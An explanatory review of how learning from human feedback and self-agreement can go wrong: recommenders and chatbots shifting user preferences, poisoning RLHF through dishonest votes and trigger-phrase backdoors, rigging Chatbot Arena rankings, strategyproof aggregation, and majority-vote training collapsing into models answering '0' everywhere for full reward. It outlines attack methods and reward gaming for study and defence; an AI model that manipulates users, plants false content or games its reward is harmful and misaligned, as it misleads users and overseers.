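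Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other on the next step. In the other, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, so a learner that counts only immediate rewards should always defect.

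Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner still counted only immediate rewards. A learner that has been cooperating starts each round in a better position, so it scores well against the others and the method copies it. Selection therefore rewards cooperation for its later benefits, which the learner's own training ignores.

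Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed even without selection and ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves came right after other cooperative moves, when rewards are higher. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperating.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner collects the benefit of each investment. In the small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training improved accuracy faster there, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy,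 population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, so weaker learners may have been unable to exploit the incentive. Articles change readers by design in this simulation, so it can't show how strongly real articles do.

Companies do something similar when they train several versions of a chatbot, test them on live users and keep the one with the best engagement. Each version may learn only from ratings of single replies, but a test lasting days also measures how earlier replies affect whether people come back. OpenAI's test of HH counted usage this way. There is no evidence that HH did well in the test because it changed what users wanted, but a company can't rule this out just because it trains only on ratings of single replies.

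Repeated retraining can also reveal the incentive. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Although it appears to look only one step ahead, the length of a session also depends on later recommendations. They show that the recommender will eventually behave as if it had planned over the whole session if the company keeps deploying it, collecting new data and retraining it. This result requires accurate predictions and users whose responses follow stable rules.

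### Simulated recommenders and real feeds

An earlier experiment tested whether developers could forecast such changes before release. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to find more satisfying. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over ten steps. They then scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

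| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' preferences at the time and worst on the other two measures. It pushed most users towards one small region of possible tastes, where their choices were more predictable. Training on all three scores largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting drop in engagement slight, but it was about 30% and left engagement below the short-sighted recommender's level, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

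A real company can't read its users' preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm. It predicted that the long-term recommender would score 1.28 by users' original preferences, but the true score was −0.08. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they say real users may behave differently.

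Experiments on real platforms show that feeds affect people, but they have mostly measured outcomes other than what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing the feed shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows that a recommender learned to change preferences in order to raise its score.

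### What chatbots do to later choices

Recent experiments with chatbots measure preferences more directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect could have been temporary. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks and found the change its title describes. A chatbot can become more attractive without getting any better if it makes talking to other people seem like hard work.

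Preferences can also move away from what a chatbot offers. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging by 11 percentage points. Over the following month, ratings of these chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. People did not find the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful overall. A company that trained on first impressions would overestimate how much its users wanted a companion.

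These studies show that talking to a chatbot can change what people want. They do not show that training has taught a chatbot to exploit this. Personalisation could make such training more effective. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that people who interact with AI for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find its content persuasive.

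### A tutor who gives a pupil a taste for mathematics

Not all influence on preferences is suspect. Developers sometimes influence raters on purpose, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to bring people's choices closer to the formula that training assumes. Education also depends on changing what people want. Suppose an AI tutor teaches a ten-year-old who finds mathematics dull and would rather draw. A year later, she does puzzles for pleasure and draws less. The tutor has made her worse off by her original preferences but much better off by her new ones, and her scores could be the same as the outrage reader's.

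Philosophers have proposed tests for similar cases, in which an institution nudges people towards a choice. Paul and Sunstein, whose work Carroll and colleagues review, consider a nudge legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce that judgement, and suggests that people should consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. This second test rules out the outrage feed if the reader would have objected at the start.

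The pupil might have objected too. But under Pettigrew's test, people can give weight to the values they hold at other times. She could find fractions boring and still be glad to become someone who enjoys them. At ten, she may have no settled view on this, so her parents and teachers have to judge partly for her.

Other definitions focus on secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. The developer of a good AI tutor can tell the pupil and her parents that it picks puzzles she is likely to enjoy, in the hope that she will come to like the subject, and the method should still work. If explaining a method would stop it from working, that is a sign of manipulation.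 But openness isn't enough, because a news company could announce that it trains its feed on engagement and still give readers a taste for outrage that they would have refused.

Kanwal and Tran propose several limits that apply together. A system should not move preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, which in education could be a human tutor. It should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and people should endorse the result at the end. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

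The endorsement rule alone would allow the outrage feed, because it relies on the person's final preferences. The limit on influence can rule out that feed, but it could also penalise an AI tutor for being much better than human tutors at getting students interested in mathematics. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be or which baseline to use.

How the tutor produced the change probably matters more than how large the change is. Two tutors could leave the pupil equally enthusiastic. One gives her problems she can just manage and explains her mistakes, so she learns to tackle unfamiliar problems alone. The other relies on streaks, flattery and jokes about drawing, and she enjoys mathematics only inside the app. She would give both tutors top ratings, so telling them apart requires another test, such as removing the tutor for a month, seeing whether she still does puzzles,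 and asking her what she now thinks of drawing. Even if she draws less only because she likes mathematics more, her parents and teachers may disagree about whether she has lost something.

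## Users who rate dishonestly to steer a model

Someone who knows that a company trains on ratings can rate dishonestly to steer the model, whereas users who enjoy flattery, or whose tastes a feed has changed, still mean the ratings they give. In feedback poisoning, a person gives dishonest ratings to make the model worse for others, for example by upvoting a false claim so that the model repeats it. In strategic feedback, a person exaggerates a sincere preference to give it more weight. A user who slightly prefers blunt answers might give every tactful one the lowest rating, because a moderate rating would change the model less.

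Poisoning and strategic feedback need different remedies. A company would want to find and delete a poisoner's ratings. A strategic user's ratings contain a real preference that deserves to count, so the company needs to combine ratings in a way that ensures users gain nothing by exaggerating.

### Planting false claims with votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a chatbot's users can change what the model tells other people only by writing prompts and rating its replies. Many earlier poisoning attacks assumed an attacker who could write both the prompts and the responses in the training data.

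The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes states a falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood and downvotes the correct answer. The team first checked that models would produce the falsehoods. GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, and two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, in 47% and 68%.

The main experiments used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. For comparison, the team also included a privileged attacker who could write false answers directly into the training data. They then tested the model with two-option and open questions.

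| Attacker and target | Chose the false or insecure option | Gave it in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user, invented creatures | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | No lasting effect |
| Ordinary user, fake financial news | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Ordinary user, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time for invented creatures and 34% of the time for financial news, so the increases are large. However, random guessing between two options would be wrong half the time. The results of 51% and 53% therefore suggest that training left the model close to guessing, while 65% and 81% suggest that it came to favour the false statement.

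The open answers are closer to what other users would see, and the ordinary user succeeded in changing them only with code. The model switched off a check that protects web connections from interception in 60% of open coding tasks. False claims about creatures and markets did not carry over to open answers even when 40% of the ratings were poisoned, but they appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a habit it already has than to replace something it knows.

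The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the privileged attack, and it stayed near 60% after the ordinary user's attack with invented creatures. A company that relied on such benchmarks would miss the damage.

The choice of training method seems to matter more than Hillel and colleagues suggest. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, they report 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. These figures are far lower than their KTO results, though they call the two comparable.

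The experiments used only 7-billion-parameter models and did not reproduce a provider's full pipeline, which might filter out suspicious accounts or limit how many ratings one person can contribute. A provider may also train a reward model on the ratings, as Meta did with hearts, so a planted claim would have to influence the reward model before it reached the chatbot. The experiments show that votes can add false content to a model, but they do not show that one person could do this to a leading chatbot today.

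*Users as Annotators* (2025) offers one possible filter. It uses known gaps in quality between models to estimate how reliable an unvetted user is, and weights that user's choices accordingly. This should catch careless raters, but a poisoner who votes honestly on everything except one topic would probably still be rated reliable.

### Why more data may not dilute an attack

Two hundred dishonest ratings make up a tenth of a dataset of 2,000 but a tiny share of a large product's feedback. The small share protects the product only if an attack's success depends on the proportion of dishonest ratings. If it depends on their number, 200 could do as much harm among millions of ratings as among thousands.

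In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of its training text. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

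The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. These attackers wrote the training text themselves, which is more power than a voter has. But Hillel and colleagues found a similar result with votes, where 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose fake financial news 73% of the time.

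One proposed explanation is that poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary examples mostly concern other things and don't counteract them. The fine-tuning experiment fits this explanation. The extra clean data consisted of harmless requests, so none of it taught the model to refuse when the trigger appeared.

If this is right, honest ratings dilute an attack when they concern the same question. A false claim about a famous person would get many honest downvotes, but one about an obscure company might get none, however many people use the model.

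A company can also restore dilution by training on a random sample of fixed size. Suppose 250 of 10 million ratings are bad and the company trains on 100,000 of the 10 million. The sample will contain two or three bad ratings on average, and doubling the number of honest users halves that number. This works only if the number of attackers doesn't grow along with the product.

Further training on clean data may also help. Souly and colleagues implanted another behaviour, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and found that it slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They did not test whether such behaviours survive the full post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

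### Rigging a leaderboard

Dishonest raters can also target public rankings, where votes influence which models developers and customers choose. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the same kind of formula that reward models use for pairs of responses.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on a copy of Chatbot Arena's public record, which held about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. The obvious attack, voting for the target model whenever it appears, is slow because any one model takes part in only about 1% of comparisons.

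A rigger can do better by voting strategically in every comparison, because the scores depend on one another. Suppose the target has often beaten model A. A vote for A over model B raises A's score, which makes the target's past wins over A count for more and so raises the target's score too. In the simulation, this method raised the target five or six places even when the target never appeared in the new comparisons.

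With this method, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes, equal to about 1.2% of the votes already recorded, target models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the rigger voted only on the target. These figures are for a rigger who knows which models wrote the answers. When the rigger could identify the models in only half of the comparisons, the gain fell to between four and six places. Hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because a classifier trained on answers from 25 models identified the right one about 79% of the time.

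Min and colleagues tried three defences:

- Suspending users who repeat the same vote many times removed 80% of the gain from a simple attack that abstains unless the target appears. A rigger can avoid this by varying the votes.
- A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught some riggers. When one type of rigger cast about a fifth of their votes normally, the test caught only 20% of them, and they lost less than 15% of their gain.
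- Discarding votes that contradict the models' past results reduced the gain, but even the strictest version left a rise of six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes from people with unusual tastes.

Chatbot Arena already looked for bots and anomalous voting, and cancelled votes when an answer revealed the model's name. The researchers told the site's operators about the risk in September 2024. Their data end in January 2025, so the results don't reflect any protections added since.

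### Exaggerating a sincere preference

Filters are a poor answer to strategic feedback, because the people who give it are legitimate users with real preferences. Suppose three users want a model to have different levels of bluntness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer sets the model to the average of their reports. If the third user reports 1 instead of 0.6, the average changes from

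$$\frac{0.2+0.4+0.6}{3} = 0.4 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.2+0.4+1}{3} \approx 0.53.$$

The third user is now 0.07 from their ideal instead of 0.2, and both of the others are worse off.

If the other two respond, the first by reporting 0 and the second by reporting 0.2, the average returns to 0.4, and none of the three can gain by changing their report again. In this example, the model ends up where honest reports would have put it. But the developer sees reports of 0, 0.2 and 1, and would think the users are far more divided than they are.

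Under the median, the model takes the middle report. The third user's exaggeration changes nothing, because 0.4 is still in the middle. Reporting a value below 0.4 could move the median, but only away from the third user's ideal. The same reasoning applies to the other two users, so each does best by being honest. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

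People exaggerate when it benefits them. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, cite the clothing company Zara, whose demand forecasts used store managers' requests for stock. Managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce.

RLHF usually collects choices between two responses instead of numbers, so raters exaggerate by choosing one kind of response more often than they honestly would. A rater who mildly prefers blunt answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time, but can make the preference look much stronger by choosing them every time. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that under ordinary RLHF, with everyone's ratings pooled, overstating a preference in this way always helps the rater. They also prove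 that the incentive disappears if raters already choose their preferred side every time, because they can't send a stronger signal.

Raters can also misreport which response they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, reward learning acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each option ranked below it. A rater can then help a favourite response by voting against its strongest rival, even when they prefer that rival to the other response shown.

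### What resistance to manipulation costs

Huang and colleagues note that, for a single number, the sum of squared distances from the median to users' ideals is never more than twice the smallest possible sum. If 51 users have an ideal of 0 and 50 have an ideal of 1, the median is 0 and the sum is 50. The average, about 0.495, gives the smallest possible sum, about 25.

Making a rule strategyproof, so that nobody gains by rating dishonestly, can add more error when a model has more adjustable parts. For linear regression with $d$ coefficients, the best strategyproof rule without randomness can have up to $d+1$ times the smallest possible squared error. With 100 coefficients, that is a factor of 101, although the error may be much lower on typical data. Choosing partly at random keeps the factor below 2 if people judge the result by its absolute distance from their ideal. If they judge it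 by squared distance, randomness doesn't improve the worst case.

Taking the median on each question separately can also produce inconsistent answers. Suppose three users divide a model's effort among accuracy, warmth and brevity, and each gives 0.8 to a different aim and 0.1 to the other two. The median for every aim is 0.1, so the medians add up to only 0.3 and leave 70% of the effort unassigned. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of connected questions, no rule that treats people equally and the possible answers neutrally can be both consistent and immune to manipulation.

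Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to RLHF. One of their examples has two raters and two responses. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on each, while B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total benefit of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their reports on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

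Under one existing method, a single strategic rater among many can provably destroy almost all of the total benefit in the worst case. A strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by rating dishonestly, prevents this but can also lose most of the benefit. A classic theorem about voting shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, unless voters' possible preferences are restricted. Either rule can leave almost everyone dissatisfied. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method therefore achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or 1% with 100 raters.

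Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It estimates from each rater's choices how much that person values each feature of a response, and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the bounds are

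$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of total benefit} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain from lying. More raters reduce the first part of the loss but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, each must make four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many in total.

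These are mathematical guarantees, and the paper reports no experiments. It assumes that a policy can combine the features in any proportion, but a real answer can't be both very brief and very detailed. The method also needs many comparisons from each person, but most chatbot users rate only a few replies. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a setting better suited to such methods, where a platform repeatedly collects feedback from the same workers and has to discourage several of them from misreporting.

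Wojtowicz and colleagues used records of real choices to measure how much benefit is lost under their strategyproof rule, called a random dictatorship. For each question, the rule picks a person at random and answers as that person would. The researchers compared the rule's total benefit with the highest possible total, which counts strong preferences more than weak ones. The table also shows the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides.

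| Choices | Benefit lost | Average majority gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more. The figure for language models is a rough estimate, since it comes from 2,387 annotators and relies on a summary of each response in 15 features. It also exaggerates what a developer would give up by switching from current practice. The paper proves that ordinary RLHF has the same effect as a random dictatorship if raters always choose the side they prefer and each has the same influence on every question. Under those conditions, developers already bear this loss. To avoid it, they would have to learn how strongly people feel, which strategic raters misreport.

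A developer might settle for limiting what a dishonest group can gain. The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) guarantees that a group making up a share $w$ of the population can't push the probability of its favourite response above $(1+w)/2$. But for a group of 2%, that limit is 51%, which is weak protection against a determined minority.

Even the median protects honest users only if each person has one vote. If the user whose ideal is 0.6 opens two more accounts and reports 0.6 from each, the reports become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the median moves from 0.4 to 0.6. On an obscure topic, a poisoner may not need extra accounts, because if nobody else rates the answers, the poisoner's vote is the median.

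## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer who can't trust the raters can instead reward a model for agreeing with itself. These coherence signals need no labels, so they can cover any question a developer can write down, perhaps including questions too hard for people to mark. The method relies on a model's mistakes being more varied than its correct answers, as they often are. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the answer a model gives most often is more likely to be right than a single attempt.

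### Three kinds of coherence reward

The simplest reward is a majority vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. A solution earned 1 if it ended in that answer and 0 otherwise, and they trained the model on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the same reward to train a model on the questions it will be tested on, which is possible because the method doesn't require the correct answers.

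Confidence rewards don't compare attempts at all. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested one called self-certainty:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_t\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response, $p_t$ is the model's prediction for the next word at step $t$, and $U$ gives every word the same probability. With a vocabulary of four words, a prediction of 25% for each scores 0. Putting 70% on one word and 10% on each of the others scores 0.43, and putting 97% on one and 1% on each of the others scores 2.08. Some developers instead reward low entropy, which also favours predictions concentrated on a few words, but neither score depends on whether the answer is right.

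*Internal coherence maximisation*, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), labels a whole dataset at once, for example by marking a thousand claims true or false. It looks for labels with high mutual predictability, meaning that the model would guess each label after seeing all the others:

$$\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}\big)$$

Marking every claim true would make every label easy to guess, so the method also enforces logical consistency. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels everything and a program repairs the contradictions. The program then splits the data into parts and relabels each part using a copy of the model trained on the labels of the other parts. After several rounds of relabelling and repair, the developer trains the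 model on the final labels.

### Coherence without truth

Suppose a model believes that 1 March fell on a Monday, when it was really a Tuesday. Asked about other dates, it puts 2 March on a Tuesday, 8 March on a Monday and 31 March on a Wednesday. These answers are consistent with each other but all wrong, so a coherence reward would not correct them. Correcting them requires checking a real calendar. The model would even lose reward for getting 8 March right, because that answer would contradict the rest.

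The same problem affects mutual predictability. Labels that record what most people believe may be as easy to predict from one another as labels that record the truth. The two sets agree on most claims, so a developer who checks only easy claims can't tell which set the method has found.

### How a wrong majority grows

The simplest case is one question with three possible answers. A model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.45, the right one with probability 0.35 and some other answer with probability 0.20. We reward each answer by the chance that another attempt would agree with it, which is just the answer's own probability. Suppose each update multiplies a probability $p_i$ by $e^{2p_i}$ and then rescales the results to add up to one:

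$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{2p_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{2p_j}}$$

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The first update raises the log-odds of the wrong answer over the right one by 0.2, the second by 0.38 and the third by 0.72. The updates grow because a larger lead brings a larger reward, which widens the lead further.

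The same process helps when the right answer starts out as the most likely one. In a set of 100 questions, the right answer might start with probability 0.45 and a wrong one with 0.35 on 70 questions, with the two probabilities swapped on the other 30. A single attempt is then right 42% of the time before training and 67% of the time after four updates, and accuracy approaches 70% as training continues. With these starting probabilities, a model that ends up always giving its initially most likely answer becomes more accurate on average if that answer is right on more than about 39% of questions, so the average can improve even when the most likely answer is wrong on most questions.

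However, the majority answer is right on the same 70 questions before and after training. On the other 30, the right answer appeared in about a third of attempts before training and hardly appears afterward. A user who asks once is better off on average, but a user who can check several attempts and keep the best one is now less likely to find a right answer to those 30 questions.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the general result as a proposition about model collapse. The model samples $n$ responses to one prompt, and the most common answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. As gradient ascent on this reward proceeds, the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gives the highest probability, converges to 1. If $y^*$ is wrong, the model ends up certain of it while earning full reward.

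The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model would in principle stop the model just short of certainty, but in practice it hardly matters. With the penalty coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the best policy's odds of giving an answer that earns a reward of 1 rather than 0 are $e^{1000}$ times the starting model's odds.

These results suggest a limit on how far training without labels can scale. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this view to He, Zuo and colleagues, whose 2026 paper examines how far such training can scale. On this view, voting can make a model more consistent in giving its most common answer to each question, but it can't supply information about correctness that the model lacks. The gains therefore end once the model always gives its most common answer.

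### Early gains and later collapse

The early gains can be large. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, vote training roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy with each of the three training sets, and with two of them it matched training on the true answers.

On the third and largest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell, whereas it kept improving when the model was trained with true answers. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of the final performance achieved with true answers. When accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on another set, MATH, for more than two passes produced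 a similar collapse.

A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward even if it ignores the question. The three-answer example can't show this because it treats each question separately. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to produce this behavior whenever it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues warned that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman and colleagues later saw almost exactly this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained by majority vote on science questions. Accuracy rose at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 both to a question about a sucrose solution and to one about a moment of inertia. It reached the correct answers, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, in its written reasoning but still gave 0 as its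 final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it received full reward, though anyone who read a few solutions would have noticed the problem.

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether vote training works beyond the models on which it became popular. Among their smaller models, it gave lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, and it failed in other Qwen and Llama models. Training on self-certainty did worse, collapsing in every setting. Even the one model that remained stable under majority voting in mathematics collapsed after about 200 steps. Shafayat and colleagues used a larger model from the same specialised family, so their doubling of accuracy is weak evidence about models in general.

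Success seems to depend on whether a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning starts. Using an AI judge, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models often reached correct answers in mathematics through steps that didn't justify them. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked reasoning before the reinforcement learning, majority voting began to help. Training on final answers alone didn't have this effect. Adding about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand increased the benefit of worked reasoning.

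A warning sign can appear before accuracy falls. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Yang, Xia and colleagues tracked how many of a model's attempts matched its majority answer. This share rose much faster when the model was trained on majority votes than when it was trained on true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after the share reached its ceiling. Final accuracy on AIME 2024 competition problems was 22% with votes and 63% with true answers. Part of that gap must come from memorisation, since both models trained on the problems used to test them. One version of their remedy combines better voting with less weight on questions that produce few distinct answers. It raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.3%, so most of the gap remained.

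### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Some results suggest that training on majority votes does more than strengthen a model's existing favourite answer to each question. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL experiment in which majority accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training had only made the favourite answers more frequent, majority accuracy would not have changed.

Their explanation is that the model doesn't learn from each question separately. Each update adds up the contributions from many questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels shift the parameters in the same direction.

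As a rough example, suppose 256 questions each contribute one unit of push in the same useful direction, and 64 wrong labels each add one unit of error. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ units, compared with a useful push of 256. If they all point the same way, they add up to 64.

The full result compares the misdirected part of the update with the update from true answers. If a share $\varepsilon$ of questions has wrong labels, this ratio approaches

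$$\varepsilon\, \frac{s_e}{s_g} \sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

as the batch grows. Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the pushes from true answers, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each set lines up across questions. If the errors don't line up at all, $\rho_e$ is zero and the misdirection vanishes, however many labels are wrong.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by computing the updates from votes and from true answers on the same responses. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error. They then corrupted the true labels of one model, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

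| Labels flipped | Cosine after random flips | Cosine after flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Estimates slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Random flips did not change the update's direction, even at 30%, but the length rule made it point against the true update. Rewarding self-certainty gave a cosine of 0.90 in the same model because it favours confident wording on every question. This helps explain why confidence rewards did worse than votes in Rahman and colleagues' experiments.

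Rahman and colleagues also found that some models tolerate many wrong labels. They replaced true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, the same label a mistaken vote would give. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse once 50% were corrupted.

But the results can differ even when the updates match. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH-500. Training with votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with true answers. So most of the benefit was still the sharpening described in the three-answer example.

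Vote training did more than sharpen the model's existing answers. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. Vote training corrected 13 of these, though the model never trained on them. That is about three times the rate at which majorities change when researchers only draw new samples.

### When votes stop cancelling

The evidence of cancellation and of collapse mostly comes from different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues followed 20 large updates covering about 5,000 problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy on DAPO peak after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, spread over several hundred small updates. Wilson and colleagues also found that their vote-trained model's outputs became much more random after step 15, but they didn't study what happened next.

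Their theory gives a plausible account of the later collapse. Wrong votes on different questions, such as one about a triangle and one about a probability, usually have little in common, so the errors cancel. But once a model answers "0" often enough to win the vote on many questions, it is making the same mistake on all of them. The errors then no longer cancel, and larger batches no longer help.

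Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when many questions share a misconception, and when a model sees the same questions repeatedly until the errors accumulate. Even on fresh questions, the errors built up slightly faster over nine steps than unrelated errors would. Repetition can't fully explain collapse, because accuracy on DAPO peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the 17,398 problems.

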